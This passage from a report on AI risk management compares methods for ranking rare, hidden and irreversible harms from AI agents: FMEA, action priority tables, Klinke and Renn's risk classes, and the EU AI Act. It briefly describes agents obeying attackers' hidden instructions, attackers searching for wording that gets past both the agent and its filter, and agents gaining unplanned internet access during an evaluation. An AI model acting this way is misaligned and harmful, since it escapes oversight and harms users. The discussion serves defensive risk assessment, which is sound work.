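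This calculation justifies little spending on preventing the rarest catastrophes. If the same accident had a chance of one in a million a year, removing the risk entirely would be worth £1,650 over 20 years. Even with a factor of ten, the company would need to spend no more than £16,500. In such cases, protection comes from the requirement to follow good practice whatever the estimate. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the framework of three regions, but did not plan to change the framework's principles.

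### When the analysis itself may be wrong

All limits on probability have a weakness that gets worse as the probabilities get smaller. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *p* is the expert's estimate, *f* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and *q* is the chance of the catastrophe in that case, the full probability is

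$$P=(1-f)\,p+f\,q$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

$$P\approx 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

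A one-in-a-thousand chance that an analysis is seriously flawed is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. An analysis can also fail in several places. If there is a 99.9% chance that the underlying theory is adequate, a 99% chance that the model based on it is adequate, and a 99.9% chance that the calculation is correct, the chance of at least one failure is 1.2%.

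The most extreme estimates are the most exposed to this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support a probability that small.

Ord and colleagues point out that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher. They agree that for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. A harder problem is that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is usually a guess. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the answer above would be about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure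 isn't trustworthy, without providing a reliable replacement.

A second, independent safety argument helps more than a more careful version of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For an AI agent, a team might base one argument on the model's behavior in tests and the other on a spending limit that the bank enforces. Two test suites written by the same people would not be independent.

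### The Challenger estimates and expert judgement

Expert estimates of the same risk can be far apart, as they were for the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official inquiry and found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA would have expected to lose one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

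*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% at the engineers' estimated rate and 0.025% at the managers'. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011. At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million.

The night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in the cold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their warning with warnings about AI, which also lack large statistical trials to support them. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed judgements.

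Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* and found little support for the idea that experts can supply reliable probabilities when data is missing. In one study, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at estimating death rates, although they worked with such figures. Where nobody could know the answer until later, experts gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no more accurate.

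The main reason is a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an engineer who estimates a one-in-a-million failure may never learn whether the figure was right. The evidence is also incomplete, because many of the studies showed only that experts and lay people gave different answers, not which group was more accurate.

Rae and Alexander think experts deserve extra weight on well-understood causes, such as how a loaded structure will bend. A team should therefore ask its security engineer how an agent could reach the backups, but put much less trust in the engineer's estimate of how often it will. If the team needs a number anyway, it should ask several people separately and take a plain average, because Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions are more accurate. For the shuttle, averaging the engineers'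 estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives about 1 in 200. That is less accurate than the engineers' estimate but far more accurate than the managers', and before the accident NASA had no record of losses it could use to judge which group was right.

### Should ruin be excluded outright?

If nobody can estimate tiny probabilities well, one response is to stop weighing them. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that people should rule out any action that risks ruining a whole society or ecosystem. Their argument starts from the way small risks add up when repeated. A business that takes a 1% risk of bankruptcy each month has only a 30% chance of surviving ten years, however profitable the other months are. An average over many businesses hides this because it includes the winners' profits, which don't help the businesses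 that failed. The average is even less relevant to a single society, since nobody would be left to benefit from it after ruin.

Taleb and colleagues apply the rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. They leave local harms, including most accidents, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. By this standard, a deleted company database would not count as ruin, even if the company closed.

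The argument is strong against repeatedly taking the same avoidable risk, but weaker as a case for an absolute ban. A risk of one in a trillion a year adds up to only about one in a billion over a thousand years, and people might reasonably accept that for a large benefit. Every option may also carry some risk of ruin. A society that bans a technology might lack it when a pandemic comes, so it would have to compare the probabilities of the two dangers instead of relying on a rule against all ruin.

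#### Weitzman's heavy tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without a ban. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that extreme outcomes can dominate expected harm, however unlikely they are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of larger losses falls slowly. A simple example is

$$P(\text{loss}\ge x)=\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

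where *x*₀ is the smallest loss. (This α describes how fast the tail falls and is not a regulator's choice.) If *x*₀ is $1 million, the expected loss depends on α and on how large a loss is possible:

| α | Losses up to $100 billion | Losses up to $100 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1.1 | $7.8 million | $9.4 million | $11 million |
| 1 | $12.5 million | $19.4 million | Infinite |
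| 0.5 | $630 million | $20 billion | Infinite |

When α = 2, the worst losses are so rare that the limit hardly matters, but when α = 0.5 they account for nearly all of the loss. A team with a few dozen incidents, all fairly small, can't tell which row applies to it.

Weitzman argued more generally that people have limited data from which to learn how widely outcomes vary, and that this uncertainty by itself makes the tail heavier. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more the less people have left, with no upper limit. The expected harm can then be infinite even though nobody can lose more than everything. Economists call this result the dismal theorem because it implies that society should pay almost any amount to reduce the risk.

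#### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm of losing nearly everything has no upper bound. He found the second assumption implausible because it means people would give up almost all they have to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of catastrophe, which societies don't do for risks such as asteroids.

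Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to change policy as the evidence came in. This argument is much weaker for hidden harms, because people can't correct a harm they haven't noticed.

Nordhaus seems right that a sensible calculation needs a limit on harm, and Weitzman accepted that the infinity should not be taken literally. But even with a limit, someone has to choose between $100 billion and $100 trillion in the last row of the table, and that choice changes the answer by a factor of about 30.

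#### The objection from minute probabilities

If a list is ranked by expected harm, anyone can move an entry to the top by imagining a larger harm. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a harm of 10²⁰ units has an expected value of 100,000, which outranks a harm of 10,000 units that is certain to happen. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

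*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people have claimed are very far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't help a team whose register lists a one-in-a-quadrillion harm from a single agent.

If the team ignored every risk with a probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion, anyone could split a serious risk into a thousand smaller ones and ignore them all. Ord and colleagues' argument also implies that the team couldn't reliably tell which side of the cut-off an entry was on.

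Requiring a mechanism works better than either a cut-off or an unlimited calculation. The team reviews a catastrophe if someone can describe, step by step, how this agent with these permissions could cause it. A deleted backup easily passes this test, but the mugger's story fails however large the number in it. The test's weakness is that it also excludes harms whose mechanism nobody has thought of, as it would have excluded ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons before the 1970s.

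### What carries over to AI agents

Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents mainly through probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, then combine the failure rates of the parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. A model's behaviour also changes with further training and new releases. And an AI system can fail in ways its designers never listed, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained access to the internet during an evaluation.

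Wisakanto and colleagues still trace causes but replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, follow each path to a harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every rating. A workbook then combines the ratings into a report card.

The bands show uncertainty, but they widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose a theft requires an attacker to target the agent in a given year, the agent to obey the attacker's hidden instruction, a filter to miss it, and the staff to notice the payment too late. If the team can only say that each step has a 1% to 10% chance, given the steps before it, the yearly chance of a theft is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. That range is too wide to show whether the agent meets a limit like aviation's. It also depends on the kind of expert judgement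 that Rae and Alexander found unreliable. They found mixed evidence on whether dividing a problem into steps improves forecasts. The written assumptions may be more useful than the final rating, because a colleague can check them.

Attackers make the bands still less certain. Unlike a failing valve, an attacker can choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage. Attackers can also try many requests, keep the one that works and send it again. A request that ordinary users would send one time in a billion may cause the failure every time an attacker uses it. The likelihood of failure then depends mostly on how hard the request is to find, which can change overnight if somebody publishes it. An attacker may also look for wording that gets past both the agent and the filter, so the team can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

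TU Delft describes how the Dutch line for individual sites can be derived from a national limit by dividing the risk among 1,000 independent installations. If the installations were 1,000 copies of one agent that always failed together, the same method would require each copy to be 1,000 times safer. A developer should therefore set one limit for all copies together and recheck the agent against it as sales grow.

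The safety engineering rules that need no failure rate carry over best to AI agents. A team can assume that the agent will at some point take the worst action its permissions allow, and then check what would prevent a catastrophe. For an agent that pays suppliers, a daily limit at the bank might do so. A second language model that reviews payments is a weaker safeguard, since the same input may cause both models to err. If nothing would prevent the catastrophe, the team has to reduce the permissions or add a safeguard, however unlikely it thinks the action is. This makes the agent somewhat less useful, and the team will sometimes guard against an action that would never have happened, but for catastrophic entries that is usually better than trusting a made-up probability.

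The single-failure rule doesn't help with slow or thinly spread harms. When a profession gradually loses its skills, no single action causes the loss, so a second safeguard has nothing to block. A team could instead set a limit on how far conditions may deteriorate. For example, a firm could require at least two employees to be able to close the monthly accounts without the agent, and test this once a year.

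## Combining several ratings into one order of priority

A risk matrix has only two axes, likelihood and severity. A team that has also rated irreversibility, breadth, detectability and lock-in needs another way to combine its ratings into one list. It can multiply the scores, look up each combination of ratings in a table, sort the harms into classes, or separate out the widespread, irreversible harms before ranking the rest.

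### The FMEA product

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a product or process step by step and list how each step could fail. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to 1949 and an American military standard, and notes that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. The engineers give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*). A high detection score is bad, since 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

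$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

The team starts with the highest number and works down until it runs out of time or money. Because detection is one of the ratings multiplied to get that number, the method looks well suited to hidden harms.

Multiplying ratings can give very different failures the same priority, as an example in Quality Digest shows. One failure can kill the customer, but checks catch almost every case, so it scores 10 for severity, 8 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection. Another scores 3, 8 and 10 because it can at worst annoy someone, though checks miss most cases. Both products are 240.

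*Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) gives a German radiotherapy department's rating scale, which can be used to turn the scores into rough frequencies. An occurrence score of 8 means every day. A detection score of 3 means that staff miss 0.5% of cases, and a 10 means that they miss at least half. A severity score of 10 is a premature death, and a 3 is a disruption. The first failure would therefore kill a patient about every 200 days and the second would disrupt somebody's treatment at least every other day, so hardly anyone would give them equal priority.

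#### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

Multiplying ordinal scores treats them as if they were amounts. On the department's scale, raising the detection score from 3 to 10 means that staff miss at least 100 times as many failures, but the product only slightly more than triples.

The choice of numbers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one harm scores 3 for severity and 9 and 8 on the other two scales, while another scores 8, 3 and 8. The products are 216 and 192, so the first harm ranks higher. If the team had labelled its severity levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 100, the levels would have the same order and descriptions, but the products would be 648 and 1,536, and the second harm would rank higher. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one set of labels to the other.

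*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further faults that an engineer named Bowles identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of the three scores, and some of them, such as 72, can come from 24 different combinations. The same one-point change can also raise the product by different amounts. A harm scored 3 for severity and 8 on both other scales has a product of 192, as does a harm scored 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. If each becomes one point more severe, the milder harm rises to 256 and the graver one only to 216.

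Adding scores can be sound if every step on each scale stands for the same ratio, as on the logarithmic axes of a repaired risk matrix. *ISO 26262*, a safety standard for cars, comes close to this. Assessors add up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on roughly logarithmic scales, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes.

The same paper raises the question of whether a hazard is less severe because we can detect it. It isn't, but fewer people may suffer from it. If a check stops 99% of wrong payments before they leave the bank, detection reduces the number of people harmed, so it should be counted under probability. If the check only finds wrong payments a month later, it limits how long the harm lasts. A single detection score from 1 to 10 can't show which of these the team meant.

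#### Whether teams agree

People who score the same failures often disagree, and they seem to disagree most about detectability. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 possible failures in radiotherapy. They discussed the failures whose scores varied widely and could then revise their scores. Even after discussion, they found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detectability.

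Such disagreement can greatly change an entry's rank. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two institutions scored the same kind of treatment. One gave its top rank to a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times. The other ranked it 15th, largely because its detection score was only a little over a third as high. The second institution did an extra check of the calculation and measured the dose in every patient, so it may have been right about its own risk. But some raters apparently counted such safeguards, which they were not supposed to do.

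Mixing professions also lowers agreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, raters agreed more within one group than when the researchers combined two groups' scores. They thought this might be because medical physicists and radiation therapists understand quality checks differently. An agent's designers, security staff and customers would probably differ at least as much.

Even if teams agreed on their scores, the scores could be wrong. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed. The teams' estimates of how often each failure would happen had little relation to how often staff reported it. These estimates may have been more accurate than they look, because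 hospital staff don't report every mistake and 22 incidents are few. It is harder to excuse the teams for leaving out missed doses, given how many of the reported incidents involved them.

This is a serious weakness for hidden harms, which get a high product mostly because of their detection scores. Their rank therefore depends on the rating that people agree on least.

#### A narrower use

In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) accept nearly all of these criticisms and cite a study in which experienced assessors' products differed by a factor of ten. They still use the product, but to compare safeguards rather than to rank failures. They scored 44 failures in proton therapy without any patient-specific checks, then again with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the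 machine's log files reduced the total by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

A developer could compare an approval prompt with a spending limit in the same way. Different labels on the scales would change the percentages, so the gap between 40.3% and 34.7% may not reflect a real difference. The much larger gap between those two figures and the result of the second calculation is more likely to reflect one.

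### The action priority table

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the product of the three scores with a table in their joint FMEA handbook. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its own FMEA standard. The team still assigns three scores, but looks up their combination in the table to find an action priority of High, Medium or Low. If the priority is High, the team must either improve the safeguards or document why the existing ones are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do so, and if it is Low, it may.

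Severity has the most influence on the result, then occurrence, then detection. A few combinations show the difference:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 420 | Medium |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The table involves no arithmetic, so it avoids the error of multiplying ordinal scores. People still had to decide what priority each combination of ratings should get, as with the cells of a risk matrix. They made those decisions for the handbook's own rating scales, and Kornek and Bert point out that a team with other scales should review the table before using it.

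Occurrence counts for more than detection because the handbook favours preventing failures over catching them. Quality Digest applies the table to a factory where workers had to place a metal part correctly before drilling it. Scores of 7, 8 and 8 gave a High action priority. The factory then wired the drill, for about $25, so that it would not start unless the part was in position. This lowered the detection score to 2, and mounting errors disappeared, but the action priority stayed High because workers still misplaced the part as often as before. By the same logic, a filter that blocks an agent's bad payments would leave the entry High until the agent attempted fewer of them.

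Under the handbook's rules, inspection by a person also can't earn a detection score better than 6. An approval prompt for an agent relies on this kind of inspection, so it would be sensible to apply the same limit there.

#### What the table does to hidden harms

The table works better than the product for grave harms but worse for many hidden ones. A harm of moderate severity that is common and almost impossible to detect can have a product of 420 and still be only Medium in the table. A slow loss of users' skills might well have such scores.

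Rare catastrophes are a different problem because every entry with an occurrence score of 1 is rated Low, even if it could kill people and nobody could detect it. This rule makes sense in the handbook's scale for manufacturing, where 1 means the failure cannot physically happen. But a software team that scores anything it considers very unlikely as 1 would put its worst entries at the bottom of the list. A severity floor would prevent this.

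Rangel and colleagues compared the two methods on their 63 failures. A team using the traditional method selects the failures whose ratings have the highest products (the top quarter), plus any failure with a severity of 8 or more. A team using the newer method selects every failure rated High or Medium. Averaging the physicists' scores led to 24 failures being selected under the traditional method and 8 under the newer one. Using the worst score anyone gave raised these numbers to 30 and 38.

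In those figures, the table's selection grew almost fivefold and the traditional one by a quarter. This suggests that the table was more sensitive to differences in scoring, although Rangel and colleagues conclude that it seemed less sensitive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the table, because the traditional method always selects about a quarter of the list. For their main analysis, Rangel and colleagues combined the lowest occurrence score, the highest severity score and the average detection score. The table then selected seven failures, all among the traditional method's 30, and took less than half as long to use.

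Whether the table saves work later depends on the cut-offs. Kornek and Bert simulated 10,000 failures and added random safeguards until each failure was acceptable, which took 1.7 safeguards per failure with the table and 3.6 with the product. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations and found that the same number of failures needed action whether a team acted on products of 100 or more or on High and Medium table entries. None of these comparisons shows which method prevents more harm.

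Both methods also leave out how many people a failure affects and how long it lasts. Rangel and colleagues note that 14 of the failures in their analysis could affect many patients and might continue until the next scheduled check, while the others would affect one patient each. They suggest adding a fourth factor for this. Agent developers need that factor more than hospitals do, because one faulty release can reach every customer.

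### Klinke and Renn's six classes

Some risk scholars have given up on a single score. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, describe a scheme from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government. Besides probability and extent of damage, it considers how uncertain both are and several other qualities:

- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically;
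- persistence, or how long the damage lasts;
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the earlier state;
- delay, or the time between the first event and the damage.

Ubiquity is close to breadth. Delay is different from detection latency, which is measured from the start of the harm. The scheme also covers whether the people who bear the risk are those who benefit, and whether the risk is likely to cause public conflict.

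Klinke and Renn don't add these up. They first separate "normal" risks, which people understand well and which have limited, reversible effects. For these, probability times damage is good enough. They sort the others by their most extreme qualities into six classes named after figures from Greek myth:

| Class | Probability and damage | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low probability, high damage | A dam or nuclear plant | Reduce the possible disaster and build resilience |
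| Cyclops | Uncertain probability, high damage | An earthquake | Find out the probability and prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Both uncertain | Sudden, self-reinforcing climate change | Take precautions and improve knowledge |
| Pandora | Both uncertain; damage is wide, lasting and irreversible | Chlorofluorocarbons before the 1970s | Develop substitutes and contain the spread |
| Cassandra | Both high and fairly well known, but with a long delay | Loss of biodiversity | Make people aware and build long-term commitment |
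| Medusa | Both low according to experts, but many people are afraid | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust and involve the public |

In the story, Damocles sat at a banquet under a sword that hung by a thread. The one-eyed Cyclops saw only one side of things, like an analyst who knows the damage but not its probability. Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, gave ambiguous prophecies. Medusa's appearance turned people to stone, and her class covers risks that frighten people more than the evidence seems to justify.

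#### Pandora

Klinke and Renn use the class "Pandora's box" for changes whose damage people often discover only after the cause has spread everywhere. In the myth, the box did no harm while it stayed shut, but nobody could put its contents back once it was open.

Suppose an agent fills gaps in public databases with plausible but false entries. Other databases copy them, and other companies train models on the copies. By the time a researcher notices, nobody knows where all the copies are. A team that waits for evidence before acting will be too late to repair the damage, so better detection helps less than it usually would.

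Containment has to start before other databases copy the agent's entries. The developer could release the agent to one region first, mark every entry it writes so that others can find and remove the copies, or keep it out of databases that many others copy. These measures work even if the team can't estimate the chance of the harm, which is their main advantage over ranking by probability.

#### Cassandra

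Klinke and Renn name one class of risk after Cassandra, who correctly predicted the fall of Troy and was ignored. The probability and damage of these risks are already fairly clear, so acting on them requires no further research. People put off acting, though, because the damage comes much later. Klinke and Renn place the whole class in the area they call intolerable.

A company might know that clients who hand all their accounts to its agent will have no competent bookkeepers in six years. The manager who would have to pay for a remedy this year may have left by then, so the harm may rank first every year without anyone acting on it.

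Klinke and Renn recommend building awareness and involving the public, which seems too weak for a company where everybody is already aware. A commitment with a deadline, a budget and a named person in charge would be harder to postpone. An example is the yearly test of whether two employees can still close the accounts without the agent.

#### Limits of the classes

A team can use the classes to decide what kind of action to take, which it can't do with a score. The classes don't fully order the risks, because any two Pandora risks remain tied. A risk's class depends on what people know about the harm as well as on the harm itself. If studies confirm a Pandora risk whose damage is slow, it becomes a Cassandra risk, and the team has to change its strategy even though the agent hasn't changed.

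Klinke and Renn deliberately leave out small accidents, such as car accidents, that harm many people because a product is used everywhere. Much of the ordinary damage from agents is of this kind, so a developer needs another method for it.

### Screening before ordering

A team can separate out harms with extreme qualities, as the classes do, and still use an ordinary ranking for the others. It first reviews each harm that is both irreversible and widespread, one by one, and then ranks the rest by expected loss.

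*Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how hospitals handle trial drugs, scored the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. It kept every failure with a severity of 5, along with the top 70% by criticality score. Keeping 70% of the list saves little work, but the severity rule keeps the most severe failures on the list even when their criticality scores are low.

The reason to screen by irreversibility and breadth differs from the reason for a severity floor. Ranking by expected loss works well for correctable harms, because a team that ranks one too low will see the damage and move it up. If the harm is permanent and has already reached a million people, moving it up is too late to help them. A developer can also compensate a few people for a permanent loss, but usually not a whole population.

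The screen needs two cut-offs, for example a grade of 4 or 5 on the irreversibility scale and at least 100,000 people affected. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, and a team that wants to avoid a review can put its estimate at 95,000. Using the high end of the breadth estimate makes this harder.

For the remaining entries, the team multiplies the chance of each harm by the damage it would do before somebody notices and corrects it. The disadvantage is that the team has to put a value on every loss, including those that people don't normally express in money.

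### Counting the same thing twice

A team might instead score irreversibility, detectability and lock-in separately and multiply or add the scores. These ratings overlap, so the combined score can count the same fact several times.

If a company can restore a deleted file only while its 30-day backup lasts, late detection does damage only by making the deletion permanent. A team that scores this harm 5 for irreversibility and 4 for detectability, on scales from 1 to 5 (worst), has counted the same delay twice. Starting a weekly check might then lower the scores to 2 and 1, and their product from 20 to 2, although the company has changed only one thing.

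Late detection can also do two separate kinds of damage, and the team should count both. When a payroll agent underpays staff, each extra month adds to the loss, and after some years the employees may also lose the legal right to claim the money. The team can identify such cases by asking whether earlier notice would still help if the irreversibility stayed the same. It would for the payroll error but not for the deleted file.

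Lock-in overlaps with irreversibility because it is one reason a harm can be hard to undo. If leaving an agent is very expensive for customers because no other software reads its records, a reviewer might rate both irreversibility and lock-in 4 in the register for that one reason.

The team can avoid most of this by using each rating for only one purpose. It grades how irreversible the harm will be by the time somebody is likely to notice it, so the grade already includes the effects of late detection and any lock-in by then. It uses detection latency only to count the months of damage before anyone notices, and lock-in only to estimate how long correction will take afterwards.

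Some of FMEA's ratings also overlap. Emert and colleagues note that assessors struggle to separate occurrence from detectability because they disagree about what counts as catching an error in time. If a bank stops an agent's wrong payment within seconds, one assessor may say that a failure occurred and the bank detected it, while another may say that no failure occurred. A third may give the bank credit for stopping the payment in both scores.

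Klinke and Renn's criteria also overlap, since irreversible damage is usually persistent. This overlap matters less when the criteria only sort harms into classes, because a harm that rates as extreme on two related criteria still enters a class only once.

### A worked ranking

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant agent to 10 million users, and its register has four entries. The figures below are invented and cover the first five years.

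| Entry | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | People with a loss of grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable file deletion | 100% | 2,000 users a month lose $5,000 each, for 2 months: $20 million | $20 million | 4,000 |
| Gradual loss of users' own judgment | 20% | 1 million users lose $10 a month each through worse decisions, for 60 months: $600 million | $120 million | 1 million |
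| Purchases steered to a few sellers | 80% | Buyers and other sellers lose $10 million a month between them, for 10 months: $100 million | $80 million | 2,000 sellers that close |
| Rare simultaneous payment failure | 1% | 10 million users lose $500 each on average: $5 billion | $50 million | 200,000 |

The first three harms each do $10 million of damage a month, so their expected losses differ only because of how likely they are and how long they last. Most victims of the payment failure would pay a late fee, but 200,000 would lose insurance cover or a home.

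The team also gives each entry FMEA scores. It then applies all four methods:

| Entry | *S*, *O*, *D* | Product | Action priority | Klinke and Renn | Screen, then expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of judgment | 6, 7, 10 | 420 (1st) | Medium | Pandora | 1st |
| Steered purchases | 3, 7, 8 | 168 (2nd) | Low | Normal risk | 3rd |
| Payment failure | 9, 2, 8 | 144 (3rd) | High | Cyclops | 2nd |
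| File deletion | 7, 8, 2 | 112 (4th) | High | No class | 4th |

The product puts the entries in the same order as expected loss, but only by luck. If the team had given the payment failure an occurrence score of 3 instead of 2, its product would be 216 and it would rank second.

The action priority table gives nearly the opposite result. File deletion, which ranked last by the product, is fairly severe and very common, so it ties for first with the payment failure. The loss of judgment falls to third because the table gives little weight to its detection score. The steered purchases come last, but only because the team rated severity for a buyer who overpays slightly. If the team had rated severity for a seller who goes out of business, it might have given a 7. The product would then be 392 and the action priority High.

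In Klinke and Renn's scheme, the payment failure is a Cyclops risk, since the damage is fairly clear and the 1% is little more than a guess. The company should look for what could make every copy fail at once, and prepare a way to pay people's rent and insurance if that happens. The loss of judgment is a Pandora risk, so the company should limit the release. The steered purchases are close to a normal risk, because the company can measure prices and refund buyers. File deletion doesn't fit any category well. It isn't quite a normal risk because it is irreversible, and the scheme excludes small, frequent accidents of this kind.

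Under the fourth method, the loss of judgment and the payment failure pass the screen. The team reviews them first, starting with the one that has the larger expected loss. The steered purchases and file deletion follow, in that order.

Counting irreversibility twice would change the order again. If the team multiplied each FMEA product by its irreversibility grade, the totals would be 1,680 for the loss of judgment (grade 4), 576 for the payment failure (grade 4), 504 for the steered purchases (grade 3) and 560 for file deletion (grade 5). The steered purchases would drop from second to last. But file deletion had a severity of 7 largely because the files were gone for good, so the extra factor would count that permanence twice.

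#### Changing the weakest estimate

The weakest figure is the 20% chance that the agent really damages users' judgment, because nobody has measured it. The other figures stay the same in this table:

| Chance that the harm is real | Expected loss | Position by expected loss alone | Position after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 million | 4th | 2nd |
| 5% | $30 million | 3rd | 2nd |
| 10% | $60 million | 2nd | 1st |
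| 20% | $120 million | 1st | 1st |
| 60% | $360 million | 1st | 1st |

Ranked by expected loss alone, the entry can be anywhere from first to last. After screening, it swaps places with the payment failure if the chance is below about 8%. The other entries keep their places, with the steered purchases third and file deletion fourth.

Lowering the occurrence score from 7 to 2 would affect the other methods differently. The product would fall to 120, which ranks third, and the action priority would drop from Medium to Low. The class would not change, because a Pandora risk is uncertain by definition.

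No entry has the same position under every method. The most consistent result is that the payment failure never ranks below file deletion, though the two tie in the action priority table. Even this depends partly on the 1% figure. At 0.1%, the payment failure's expected loss would be only $5 million, less than file deletion's, and only the screen would keep it near the top.

The screen ignores probability, so the order after screening is stable but depends more on the irreversibility grade. If users recovered their judgment within a few weeks of giving up the agent, the harm would fail the screen, and its position would again depend on the 20%. The company can test this fairly cheaply by asking some long-term users to work without the agent for a month and comparing their decisions with those of people who never used it.

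The company may still fix file deletion first. A trash folder that keeps deleted files for 30 days might cost $200,000 and prevent most of a $20 million loss, and the engineers who would build it are probably not the people who would study users' judgment. The ranking matters when two remedies compete for the same people or money.

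## Which criteria AI developers and regulators use, and which harms they leave out

A company can choose its own criteria for ranking the harms in its register, but regulators and some developers have already set out theirs. European law sets out how to decide which uses of AI are high-risk, and a code of practice covers the dangers of the largest models. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their models should weigh harm, and OpenAI has also published rules for choosing which dangers to track. All of these documents include severity as a criterion, and most include irreversibility and breadth in some form, but none ranks harms by how long they would go unnoticed.

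### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on a list of high-risk uses in areas such as education, hiring and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use if it belongs to one of those areas and is at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider 11 criteria, but the Act does not weight or rank them.

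Several of the criteria concern breadth. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, and whether the harm could reach many people or fall mainly on one group. It must also consider whether those affected can realistically opt out, and whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system. These criteria protect third parties, such as job applicants, better than a count of users would.

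For irreversibility, the Commission considers how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical means available. Under the Act, however, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it threatens one of those three, so the criterion hardly separates one candidate from another. Neither a welfare payment wrongly stopped for a week nor a permanent injury counts as easily reversible. But the rule prevents developers from calling a wrongful decision harmless on the grounds that a court could overturn it.

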